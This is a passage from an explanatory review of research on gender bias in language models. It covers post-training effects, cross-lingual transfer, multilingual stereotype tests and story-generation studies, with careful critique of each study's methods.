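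Together, these experiments show that gendered words in training text influence a model's associations. But they all changed English text, and they measured the result with tests that score or rank given options, not with stories. The method is harder to apply to languages with grammatical gender, where swapping pronouns is not enough.

### What post-training changes

Post-training starts from a model that already has these associations. Researchers can follow what happens next in OLMo 3 because its developers published the model after each stage of training. During post-training, the model first learns to imitate example answers. It then learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and finally from tasks whose answers a program can check.

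Gadhia and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter version for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. They collected 9,600 stories and used another model to classify the main character's gender. Compared with the original model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Odds are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man, so multiplying them by 3.14 would raise the share of women from 50% to 76%, but from 2% to only 6%.

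Post-training added women almost everywhere, but large differences between occupations remained. Across all the stages, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for secretaries as for artists, and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters as for artists. Thaler and colleagues also found that post-trained versions of the first OLMo wrote more women but kept the stereotypical ranking of jobs.

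In both studies, the researchers gave the model without post-training the beginning of a text to continue, because such a model does not reliably follow instructions, and gave the later versions a question or an instruction. This change of prompt may explain some of the apparent effect of the first stage. The later stages of OLMo 3 all received the same prompts, but the uncertainty ranges for their odds overlap heavily, so the further increase from 2.31 to 3.14 is less certain than the steady rise makes it seem.

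The cause of the shift towards women is unknown. In the 2.1 million examples for the first stage of OLMo 3's post-training, female words were only 7.7% more frequent than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Neither finding suggests that the odds would double. By contrast, the conversations with mothers used to tune the Swahili model at least match the direction of that model's change.

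Post-training can also create differences in how a model writes about women and men. When the prompt stated the character's gender, stories about men became considerably more varied in content after every stage. Stories about women became slightly more varied after the first stage, but after the later stages they showed no statistically significant increase in variety over the original model's stories.

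Associations can also persist in models that avoid openly biased statements. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave commercial and open models lists of words and asked them to attach a name to each, for example "Ben" or "Julia" to words about career and family. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency. Across 15 stereotypes about gender, race, religion and health, average scores without step-by-step reasoning ranged from 0.41 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 0.59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

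Turning on reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, reduced Claude's score to 0.18. OpenAI's score fell to 0.13, but the reasoning test used a different model, o3, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 showed no significant change. Across the models, the link between men and careers was among the stereotypes that weakened most. The same trained Claude model gave strongly stereotyped or much more balanced answers depending on one setting, so a low score does not mean that training has removed the association.

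### How associations pass between languages

A multilingual model uses largely the same parameters for all its languages, so "engineer" in English and *mühendis* in Turkish can produce similar patterns of internal activity, known as representations. If training on English text has linked the representation of an engineer with men, a Turkish prompt may activate that link too, even though Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she".

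This could affect languages with little training text the most. If a corpus had a million English sentences about engineers and 50 in Yoruba, the Yoruba sentences would hardly change the model's shared parameters. Its Yoruba descriptions of engineers would then depend mainly on what it had learned from English.

Experiments support parts of this explanation. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that Llama 2 processed non-English prompts through internal representations closer to English than to the prompt's language. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) describes work by Cao and colleagues, who found that stereotypes from one language can influence a model's outputs in others.

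*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models in English and 29 other European languages. Across all the models and languages, the strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Transfer from English would produce this uniformity, but so would stereotypes that Europeans share. Because the test used translations of the same 16 stereotypes in every language, it could not detect local ones.

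Borrowing from English does not explain all the evidence. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found larger gender gaps in Persian than in English in all four models it tested, and the models differed from each other more in Persian. Copying the English associations would not make the gaps larger. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared English with Swahili and found that the same model produced different rates of stereotyping and completions with different meanings. It argues that bias "transforms rather than transfers", because each language's text discusses subjects such as race and migration in its own way. Those results are not specific to gender, but borrowing also does not explain why Kazemi and colleagues saw stories turn sharply male in Yoruba and not in Hausa.

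Training on several languages can reduce bias. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) trained six models of about 2.7 billion parameters from scratch. With the same total amount of text, multilingual training produced less biased models than training on one language, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Because the experiment changed the training data, it is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models. However, it covered many kinds of stereotype, not only gender, and the reason for the reduction is uncertain. A multilingual model is trained on less text in each language, and Trhlik and colleagues found that models with weaker language skills tend to show less bias (r = 0.75 across 16 standard models). The multilingual models may have been less biased partly because their language skills were weaker.

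### Tracing stereotypes inside models

Outputs alone cannot show whether two languages share an association internally. Tumurchuluun and colleagues therefore examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B using questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. The questions covered six categories of stereotype, including gender identity and age. In one example, a grandfather and his grandson try to book a taxi by phone, and the text makes clear that the grandson is struggling with the app. When asked who was uncomfortable with the phone, Llama correctly chose the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish but chose the grandfather in Dutch.

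These models process text in a series of layers. At each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a question came with the correct answer or the stereotyped one. In all three models, the classifier worked best in the layers between the middle and roughly the last third, and it worked similarly well across the languages. This evidence is correlational, because a layer can contain information that the model never uses.

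The researchers then estimated how much each layer affected the choice of answer by calculating how the answer would shift if that layer's activity came from a different version of the question. The final layer had the greatest estimated influence in every model. The layer where a stereotype was easiest to detect came earlier, by 36% to 53% of the model's depth, so it is a poor guide to where the stereotype most affects the answer.

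For the most direct test, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a layer's internal activity down into thousands of separate features. Some of the features they selected responded to gendered pronouns, others to words such as "women" and "men" or to family roles. They switched off one feature at a time and measured the change in bias on a second set of questions in English, Spanish and Dutch. Switching off a feature sometimes increased bias instead of reducing it. The average reduction was largest with one set of autoencoders for Llama and close to zero with the two sets trained on multilingual text.

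Only 6% to 18% of the features had similar effects across the languages, which suggests that most of the influence on stereotyped answers is specific to a language. The true share of features with similar effects could be higher, because the researchers counted a feature as shared only if its effects varied between languages by less than half their average size. Effects of −0.04, −0.05 and −0.06 would pass easily, while effects of −0.002, 0.001 and 0.003 would fail, although such small differences may be noise. Many features had very small effects, so some may have failed for this reason. All four languages have plenty of text online, so the experiment could not test whether models draw more on English for languages with little text.

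## Direct questions put to language models in many languages

Direct-question tests are the easiest way to compare gender bias across languages, because researchers can ask a model the same question in each language and count the answers. In some tests, the model rates a statement or chooses between "he" and "she". If a model's parameters are public, researchers can also calculate the probabilities it assigns to "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math" instead of asking for an answer.

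### How researchers build the questions

A translated question is rarely identical to the original. The personality inventory that Choi and colleagues gave to six models includes a statement about crying, which reads as follows when the person is a woman:

| Language | Statement |
|---|---|
| English | She feels like crying when she sees other people crying. |
| Korean | 그녀는 다른 사람이 우는 것을 보면 자기도 울고 싶어질 사람이다. |

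The Korean means roughly "She is someone who would feel like crying herself if she saw others cry", which is close to the English. But the English inventory's statement about being afraid to travel in bad weather is about travelling by plane in the official Korean version. If a model's gender gap on that statement differs between the languages, the difference in wording may be the reason.

Grammar can also reveal the answer to a forced choice. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (2024) had ChatGPT choose "he" or "she" to complete sentences such as one calling someone the most generous person the speaker had ever seen. The researchers left out French and Spanish, where adjectives are gendered. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, avoided the problem by removing two words at once. In one Spanish sentence about someone's job at a technology company,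 the model chooses between *Él* with *ingeniero* and *Ella* with *ingeniera*. Both pairs are grammatical, so the endings don't reveal an answer.

Researchers also have to decide where the statements come from. Translating one list into every language keeps the content roughly constant but misses any stereotype not on the list. Collecting statements separately in each language captures local stereotypes, but a difference in scores between languages may then come from the statements.

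### A personality inventory in four languages

Choi and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea used translations of the HEXACO-100, an inventory of 100 statements covering six personality traits. In January 2026 they told each model to act as a hiring manager who had decided to hire "Candidate A", gave only the candidate's sex, and asked it to rate every statement on a six-point scale. They did this 400 times for each combination of model, language and sex, which produced 1.92 million ratings. To keep statement order and scale numbering from skewing the ratings, they shuffled the statements each time and changed which number meant "strongly agree".

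For comparison, the researchers used a survey of 347,192 people in 48 countries. Women scored higher than men on Emotionality in every country they cite, with Cohen's d ranging from 0.41 in South Korea to 1.19 in Argentina. The table gives d for the models and, in brackets, the gap in points on a scale of 1 to 5, which is d multiplied by the average standard deviation.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
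|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 (0.41) | 2.04 (0.41) | 1.72 (0.53) | 1.52 (0.36) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 (0.43) | 0.93 (0.23) | 1.47 (0.42) | 1.35 (0.35) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 (0.17) | 0.64 (0.12) | 0.69 (0.24) | 0.81 (0.23) |
| Syn-Pro (Japan) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.22 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.21) | 0.32 (0.10) |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.18 (0.03) | 0.26 (0.06) | 0.52 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.03) |
| HyperCLOVA X (South Korea) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.16 (0.05) | 0.09 (0.03) | 0.18 (0.06) |
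| People | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |

The models' results span a range about 2.5 times as wide as that of the 48 countries. Seven of the 24 model results are above Argentina's, all from Claude or GPT. Ten are below South Korea's, all from the three East Asian models. Gemini's results stayed within the human range in every language.

Choi and colleagues emphasise that American models exaggerate gender differences most when people use them in other languages. The table supports this only in part. GPT-5.2 had its highest d in English, and Gemini's d was lower in Korean and Japanese than in English. The increase is mainly in the ratio to the local human figure, because the South Korean and Japanese human figures are less than half the American one. GPT-5.2's d fell from 1.76 in English to 1.47 in Japanese, but its ratio rose from 1.8 to 3.1.

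### Testing the Korean result

Claude's d in Korean is five times the South Korean human figure of 0.41, but this may be mostly because Claude's answers varied little between runs. On the five-point scale, Claude gave women an average of 3.22 and men 2.81, a gap of 0.41 points (the match with the human d is a coincidence). The standard deviation between runs was 0.20. In English the gap was the same, but the standard deviation was 0.28, so Claude's answers were more uniform in Korean but its stereotype was no larger.

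The spread is small partly because the Emotionality score averages 16 statements. Claude's Korean ratings of a single statement typically varied by almost 0.6 points between runs, and d for single statements was between 0.44 and 1.03. Averaging cancels much of this random variation. It cancels less of the variation between people in a survey, because someone who worries a lot will tend to agree with most of the statements about worrying.

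If the standard deviation among people were 0.6 points in both South Korea and the United States, the human gap would be about 0.25 points in South Korea and 0.59 points in the United States. Claude's gap in Korean would then be 1.7 times the human one, not five times. Its English answers would understate the American difference, although measured by d they exaggerate it by half. The figure of 0.6 is an assumption, but Claude's Korean gap would match the human one only if the standard deviation among South Koreans were 1.0, which would be very wide for an average of 16 answers on a five-point scale. Claude therefore probably does exaggerate the difference that South Koreans report, but by much less than a factor of five. The low results for the East Asian models are more reliable, since their gaps are small in points as well.

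People's self-reports may also not be the right comparison for a model's guesses. Choi and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, though they note that self-reports and ratings by observers show similar sex differences on this inventory. A closer comparison would be to ask South Koreans to rate a candidate knowing only the candidate's sex. If their guesses were more stereotyped than people's self-descriptions, Claude might be accurately repeating a South Korean stereotype.

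The paper also emphasizes that the candidate had already been hired, because evidence of competence usually weakens people's stereotypes. But every prompt included that information, so the experiment can't show whether it affected the models.

### Stereotypes that change when the total does not

In Japanese, Syn-Pro's gender gap in emotionality was close to the human gap (d = 0.54 against 0.47), partly because errors among the trait's four components cancelled out. The total alone would therefore make the model look well calibrated. Syn-Pro exaggerated the gap in sentimentality (0.63 against 0.39) and understated the gap in fearfulness (0.26 against 0.41). It showed practically no gap in anxiety, whereas Japanese women report slightly more anxiety than Japanese men.

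Choi and colleagues ranked the 16 Emotionality statements by the size of the gender gap and compared the rankings across languages. The average correlation was 0.44, and they concluded that the relative strength of a model's stereotypes changes from language to language. For Syn-Pro, the statement about crying ranked sixth in English and first in Japanese.

Some of this is noise, because with 400 runs per sex, chance alone shifts d by about 0.07 in either direction. Syn-Pro's English d for the crying statement was 0.09, so its rank among 16 similarly small values means little. The ranks for HyperCLOVA X, which had the lowest correlations, also mean little because it showed almost no gender gap.

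Claude's gaps are large enough to rank, and its Korean ranking correlated only weakly with its English one (0.26), compared with 0.83 between Japanese and English. This may be partly due to wording. The statement with the second-largest gap in Korean is about getting frightened more easily than other people in dangerous situations, while the English version is only about being very fearful of physical danger. A comparison with other people could easily prompt a more gendered answer.

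### Translated lists of stereotypes

Most multilingual tests measure stereotypes directly, without a personality inventory. EuroGEST, the broadest of these for gender, covers 16 stereotypes and gave largely the same results in 30 European languages. Rowe and colleagues chose European languages partly because these have enough text and tools to produce test sentences automatically. The results may not hold for languages without such text and tools.

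*SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) took more account of local stereotypes. Its dataset contains stereotypes known in 37 regions, about gender and many other characteristics, translated into 16 languages. Each comes with a template that lets researchers replace the group in the sentence with another. The study found significant differences between languages and between models in how the models recognised and reflected the stereotypes. Because the dataset covers so many characteristics, an overall difference between languages may not apply to gender.

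*Gender representation in large language models* (2026) tested 24 open models in English, German, Russian, Czech, Albanian and Serbian. It used traits from psychological research, such as dominance, weakness and giftedness, and let the models answer "nonbinary" as well as "woman" or "man". Traditional stereotypes appeared in all six languages, though their strength varied, and associations with nonbinary people differed substantially between languages. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, and concluded that the associations came from the models' parameters rather than from the sampling method.

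In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Kalhor and Bahrak used names to test for bias because Persian has no gendered pronouns. They described a person by field of study, job, favourite colour or sport and asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to suggest a name. Each model received 96 prompts 100 times, producing about 9,600 names per language. The Persian names were more often male. Gemini suggested no female names in Persian for engineering or business.

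For three of the four models, Kalhor and Bahrak's own index of gender skew contradicts their conclusion that bias is greater in Persian than in English. For each category it calculates

|2p − 1|

where p is the share of female names, and then takes the average. If a model gives 20% female names for every sport, the index is 0.6. If it gives only female names for half the sports and only male names for the rest, the index is 1, although half of all the names are female. A model can therefore suggest more women in English and still have a higher index there, as every model except Gemini did. The Persian results show a stronger tilt towards men, but they do not establish that stereotypes are stronger in Persian, which also makes them weaker evidence against the idea that models borrow their associations from English.

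The names make the results less certain. The researchers asked for Persian names in Persian and English names in English, so naming customs changed along with the language. They suggest, for example, that English names that come from colours tend to be female, which would affect the answers about favourite colours. The two programs they used to classify the names gave different results for about 13% of the Persian names but only 3% of the English ones.

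### Sentences from local Reddit posts

To avoid translated stereotypes, Sun collected 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German, translating only the search terms. A third of the posts concerned gender, and three native speakers had to agree on the stereotype in each. Six models then chose ten times between a stereotyped and a reversed version of each sentence. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B.

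The score measures how lopsided the ten choices are. A split of five to five scores 0, seven to three scores 0.4 and ten to none scores 1. On gender, the average was 0.247 in English, 0.250 in French, 0.285 in German and 0.310 in Spanish. Sun calculates that flipping a coin ten times would give 0.246 on average, because most sets of ten flips don't split evenly. The English and French averages are therefore about what random choices would produce.

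The score also doesn't measure direction, so a model that always picks the stereotype gets the same result as one that always rejects it. A low score doesn't prove fairness either. All three commercial models scored below the coin-flip figure on gender in every language, possibly because they favoured an option for its position. Sun balanced the order of the options, so a model that always chose the one labelled A could get an even split without responding to gender.

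The language differences could also come from differences in the posts. English posts from Canada scored 0.200 on gender and those from Australia 0.294, a larger gap than the one between English and Spanish. In English, posts with negative gender stereotypes scored 0.293 and those with positive ones 0.200. Sun used equal numbers of each in English but not in the other languages, so a larger share of negative posts could account for much of the higher Spanish score. Sun warns against treating the differences as effects of language and did not calculate the uncertainty from the choice of posts.

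### Testing the opposite statement

In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem with tests that compare the probabilities of two sentences, including SHADES and EuroGEST. They calculated how likely the open model Llama-3.1-8B was to continue "Boys" or "Girls" with "are good at math". The figures below are average log probabilities per token (a word or part of a word), so a figure closer to zero means the phrase is more likely.

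| | Boys | Girls | Difference (boys − girls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good at math | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| bad at math | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

From the top row alone, a researcher would conclude that the model associates girls with being good at maths. But it also associates them with being bad at maths. The model simply finds both phrases likelier after "Girls", perhaps for reasons unrelated to maths. Subtracting one difference from the other removes this general preference:

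−0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15

The result is positive, so the model links boys slightly more strongly than girls with being good at maths, which is the opposite of what the top row suggests. If "good" and "bad" were the only possible endings, "good" would have a probability of 53% for boys and 49% for girls.

Stepanova and colleagues repeated this for stereotypes from SHADES in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, using nine versions of open models. They had other models write paraphrases and opposites of each stereotype, and native speakers accepted more than 90% of the samples they checked. Depending on the model and language, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes gave contradictory results like the one about maths.

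They then measured the strength of each stereotype as mutual information, which is how well the group predicts the ending the model prefers. It runs from 0 bits, when the group makes no difference, to 1 bit, when the group fully determines the preferred ending. The maths example comes to roughly 0.001 bits. For stereotypes about people from particular regions, many models had weaker associations in Russian, Spanish and Chinese than in English. Gender stereotypes showed almost no statistically significant differences between English and the other languages, except in the two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, which appeared less biased in Russian and Chinese.

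### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparisons that could not isolate the effect of language. Sun compared different posts, and Kalhor and Bahrak compared different sets of names. In studies that use only one pair of sentences per stereotype, a general preference can also look like a stereotype. If a model assigns a higher probability to sentences about women in one language than in another, its scores will differ even if its stereotypes are the same.

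But the design of *The Missing Minimal Pair* could also hide real differences. Stepanova and colleagues removed stereotypes in which changing the group would require changing other words, such as the claim that working women can't be good mothers. Applied strictly, this rule excludes many Spanish and Russian sentences, because their adjectives must agree with "women" or "men". The comparison would leave out the sentences where grammatical gender is most likely to matter.

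Mutual information also does not measure the direction of an association. If a model linked boys with maths in English and girls with maths in Chinese, equally strongly, the two scores would be identical. The researchers averaged the changes over all gender stereotypes, so a stereotype that is stronger in Russian can cancel out one that is weaker. Their result is therefore compatible with the rearrangement Choi and colleagues describe, in which individual stereotypes change but the total stays similar.

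Noise is another possible reason for finding no difference. Stepanova and colleagues split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two random halves and ranked the stereotypes by strength in each half. The two rankings correlated at only 0.68 in English and 0.56 in Chinese. With a measure this imprecise, moderate differences between languages may not reach statistical significance.

The studies also tested different models. Stepanova and colleagues used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, while the largest gaps in the KAIST audit came from much newer commercial ones, whose sentence probabilities outsiders could not examine in the same way. Even within that audit, Claude had its highest d in Korean, GPT in English and Syn-Pro in Japanese. Tumurchuluun and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier research on stereotypes of all kinds that results vary between languages without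 a single pattern. None of these studies gives good reason to expect that one language will bring out stronger gender stereotypes in every model.

### Models that pass direct questions

A model can also do well on direct questions and still associate women and men with different things. Bai, Wang and colleagues showed this in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; final version published in 2025). They turned the Implicit Association Test into a matching exercise with names and words, like the one Apsel and Jones used.

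Most of the models that passed explicit tests of bias still matched names and words in stereotyped ways. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same pattern in ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which showed little stereotyping when asked about it directly but strong stereotyped associations otherwise. This is probably because post-training teaches models to reject recognisably sexist statements, and a matching exercise does not look like one. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own associations when the researchers asked whether it could be wrong.

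It is debatable whether such associations count as the model's real bias. The model is asked for associations, and a person who rejects a stereotype can still guess that "kitchen" is supposed to go with the woman's name. Apsel and Jones note that implicit and explicit measures of bias correlate only weakly in people. Bai and colleagues therefore also gave the models decisions to make, and found bias there as well. Bias in decisions matters more for users than bias in word matching, because a decision can affect someone even if the model would answer that it holds no stereotypes.

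A direct question can reliably show how a model answers a particular wording, and a good translation can show whether the answer changes with the language. Direct questions can also reveal stereotypes that a model states openly. A good score is harder to interpret, since the model may only have learned to recognise that kind of question. The answers also do not necessarily predict what else a model will write, as Kazemi and colleagues found with cooks.

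## Stories, scripts and other open-ended writing

Open-ended tests, in which a model writes a story, script or dialogue, matter more now that leading models do so well on short tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used question-answering test of stereotypes. But when Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write stories for *StereoTales*, every model produced associations that human raters considered harmful. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* that tests using sentence completion and short answers might miss implicit bias in longer text.

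### Short tests as predictors of longer text

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a short test can predict how biased a model's longer writing will be. The short test gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and added up the probabilities of male next words ("he", "boy") and of female ones ("she", "girl"). For the same 40 occupations, the models wrote three kinds of English text: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and simple paragraphs for people learning English.

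The researchers scored each test three ways. Neutrality is the average gap between the male and female shares, regardless of which is larger. Skew is the average male share minus the average female share. The stereotype score is the share of texts that match the occupation's majority gender minus the share that contradict it. If 80% of a model's carpenters are men and 80% of its nurses are women, its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.6 and its skew is 0. If 80% of both are men, its neutrality and skew are both 0.6 and its stereotype score is 0.

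The short test ranked seven models, all versions of Meta's Llama 2 or Google's Flan-PaLM. The correlation between its rankings and those from the longer texts averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. The model that looked least biased on the short test was never the least biased in the longer texts. Rankings from the three kinds of longer text also barely correlated with each other, with averages of 0.04 to 0.18, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write skewed user profiles.

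With only seven models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link, because a rank correlation among seven items has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. A comparison of individual occupations in the Llama 2 models also found no correlation. The study gives good reason not to rely on the short test, but it doesn't prove that the test is useless. It also provides little evidence about direct questions, because predicting the word after "accountant is" is a different task from answering a question about accountants.

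### From direct answers to scripts

Kazemi and colleagues, a team led from the World Bank, compared models' answers to direct questions with their longer writing about the same roles. The team surveyed 260 people in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States about 12 occupations and 10 household tasks. Eight models answered the same questions in a sentence or two, then wrote material for videos, podcasts, films and images from prompts such as one for a short video "featuring an American person working as a medical doctor".

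Besides GPT-5.1, the researchers tested three Llama models, Mistral Small and three models adapted to local languages: Sarvam-M for India, UlizaLlama3 for Kenya and N-ATLaS for Nigeria. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated each direct answer from −2 ("almost always" men) to +2 ("almost always" women). It also identified the main character in each script. A script scored −2 if that character was male, +2 if female, and 0 if the script was about a group or someone of no clear gender.

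The direct answers of the five general-purpose models matched local opinion well, with an average correlation of 0.81. Across all eight models, the correlation was about 0.23 lower on average in the scripts. The average male share for the general-purpose models rose from 44% in their answers to 66% in their scripts. Six of the eight models shifted significantly towards men. Sarvam-M also shifted towards men, but this could be due to chance. UlizaLlama3, the Swahili model trained on conversations with mothers, shifted towards women.

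The change varied greatly by role. The male shares below are converted from the scores for all eight models. Across all 22 roles, they average 44% in the direct answers and 60% in the scripts, a smaller rise than for the general-purpose models alone.

| Role | Direct answers | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Primary school teacher | 7% | 38% |
| Grocery shopping | 11% | 50% |
| Playing with children | 17% | 63% |
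| Farmer selling at market | 66% | 87% |
| Doctor | 70% | 58% |
| Legislator or senior official | 86% | 67% |

Fifteen roles were more male in the scripts than in the direct answers, and seven were more female. Kazemi and colleagues say the seven had little room to become more male, since the direct answers already leaned towards men. But doctors could have risen from 70%, and a lack of room would only prevent a rise, not cause a fall. The scoring may have contributed, because counting ambiguous scripts as half male pulls every role towards 50%.

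### The comparison with film and television

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the gender balance of the entertainment media in their training data. They cite research that found film and television to be about 75% male, which is closer to the models' scripts than to their direct answers. In one analysis of US prime-time television and family films, 80.5% of characters with jobs were men. A study of about 4,000 Bollywood subtitle scripts from 1950 to 2020 found that men appeared alongside occupations three to five times as often as women in nearly every decade.

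This explanation fits the average but not some of the roles. In a panel of feature films from several countries, women made up 9.5% of political officials and 15.7% of doctors and health managers. Both shares are lower than in the models' direct answers, so a model that imitated films should have made doctors and legislators more male in its scripts. Instead, women rose from 30% of doctors in direct answers to 42% in scripts, and from 14% of legislators to 33%. Film may well have influenced how models write cooks and farmers, but something else must have affected doctors and legislators. One possibility is post-training that encourages models to put women in prestigious positions, though the study did not test this.

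### Hindi, Yoruba, Swahili and Hausa

The shift towards men was concentrated in particular languages.

| Characters | Prompt language | Direct answers, male | Scripts, male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | Hindi | 51% | 84% |
| Nigerian | Yoruba | 39% | 72% |
| Kenyan | Swahili | 47% | 62% |
| Nigerian | Hausa | 41% | 50% |
| American | English | 41% | 51% |
| Nigerian | English | 43% | 51% |
| Kenyan | English | 45% | 51% |
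| Indian | English | 47% | 51% |

The increases were significantly larger under Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili prompts than under English prompts about the same country. Prompting in Hausa made no difference. The small English increases for India, Kenya and Nigeria could be due to chance, so an audit that only used English would have missed most of the shift. Kazemi and colleagues cite earlier research by Joshi and colleagues, which also found patterns of gender bias in Hindi text generation that English prompts did not reveal.

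Four features of the study make the comparison between languages less certain. The first is that the English figure is 51.3% for all four nationalities. Four separate sets of scripts are very unlikely to match to one decimal place, so the figure is probably an average over all of them. If so, English prompts still produced a nearly even split overall, but the table does not show whether Indian and American characters differed.

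In the local-language tests, the direct questions were mostly in English, with only the name of the role in a language such as Hindi or Yoruba. The script prompts were entirely in the local language. Part of the jump from 51% to 84% in Hindi may therefore come from the change of language rather than the change of task. This does not affect the comparison between Hindi and English scripts.

The wording of the Hausa prompts may explain why nothing changed. The paper's Hausa example is a request for a video about "some Nigerians" (*wasu 'yan Najeriya*) working as doctors, while the examples in the other languages are about one person. The plural avoids Hausa's separate words for a Nigerian man and a Nigerian woman, and it encourages a mixed cast. If the other Hausa prompts were also plural, they were easier to answer without making the main character a man.

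The results for Yoruba and Swahili depend on how reliably GPT-4o mini recognised gender, because both languages use the same pronoun for "he" and "she". Two people checked its classifications by reading English translations of 160 scripts. GPT-4o mini's classifications matched theirs on 69 of the 71 scripts in which both had identified a man or a woman. But a translator into English usually has to choose "he" or "she". If the translations made characters male by default, the check would have missed the same error in GPT-4o mini. The Hindi result is more reliable because Hindi verbs often mark gender.

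### How far to trust the gap

The cook is the researchers' most dramatic example but also one of their weakest. The direct question was "who typically does the following?", followed by the word "Cook", which a model could easily interpret as cooking at home. The script prompts presented cooking as an occupation, which suggests a restaurant. The difference between home and professional cooks, along with the error in the Yoruba translation, may therefore explain some of the jump from 16% male in the direct answers to 79% in the scripts.

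The scoring made the overall gap look somewhat larger. A direct answer of "most often women" scored +1, but a script could only score −2, 0 or +2. When Kazemi and colleagues reduced the direct answers to the same three values, the average shift across all eight models shrank from about 18 percentage points to 13. The smaller shift had a p-value of 0.053, so it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

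The models wrote the scripts at a temperature of 0.3. A setting this low can exaggerate an existing majority, so it may have enlarged the male majority in Hindi, but it could not have made roles male that a model mostly associates with women.

The survey's online recruitment and its 30 American respondents affect how closely the models appear to match local opinion, but the rise from 44% to 66% does not depend on the survey because it compares the models' direct answers with their own scripts.

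### Instructions to balance the characters

Kazemi and colleagues also repeated the script prompts with different added instructions. In one version they asked the model for "diverse and balanced representation across genders", in another they told it not to default to a male protagonist, and in a third they asked it to match the real demographics of the role in the country.

The request for balance and the instruction about male protagonists pushed every model except UlizaLlama3 too far towards women. For GPT-5.1, they lowered the correlation with local opinion from 0.45 to −0.22 and −0.09 respectively. A uniform increase in women across roles would not change the correlation, so the instructions must also have changed which roles had more women than others. With only 22 roles, −0.22 is not reliably below zero, so the model's choices probably became unrelated to local opinion rather than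 opposed to it. The request for realism did not push the models too far towards women, but it did not reliably improve the match with local opinion for any model.

There was no control instruction on an unrelated subject, so some of the change could come from adding any instruction. Le Jeune and colleagues found that forbidding stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations in their stories, while asking for diverse and inclusive characters left it about the same. Their count covers many characteristics besides gender, so it is not directly comparable with the World Bank figures.

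### Stories with mostly women

Other researchers have found far more women than men in generated stories. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2, each wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Women typically made up 65% to more than 80% of the main characters. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

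The prompts can explain part of the contrast with the World Bank study. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* asked for the main character's full name and used software to infer gender from it, which leaves few characters ambiguous. Its prompts named no country, and it used each model's default temperature. It covered only occupations, while almost half of the World Bank's roles were household tasks. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of specific countries and languages, and to how each study identified gender. But language cannot be the whole reason, because their English scripts about Americans were still 51% male.

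The gender balance of characters also varies by model, even among models from the same company. In the stories that Le Jeune and colleagues collected, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made 60% of its characters women, while its GPT-5 Mini made 60% of them men.

A model can write more female characters and still distribute them according to stereotypes. Suppose women make up 10%, 50% and 90% of the characters in three occupations, and developers then triple the odds that a character is female. The shares become 25%, 75% and 96%, but the occupations still rank in the same order by share of women, and most of the men are still in the first one.

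*More Women, Same Stereotypes* compared ten models' rankings of occupations with US labour statistics and with ratings of how male or female people consider each job. It used Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings put each pair of occupations in the same order, from −1 for complete reversal to +1 for complete agreement. All ten models' rankings matched the ratings better than the labour statistics, and the researchers concluded that models follow stereotypes more closely than reality.

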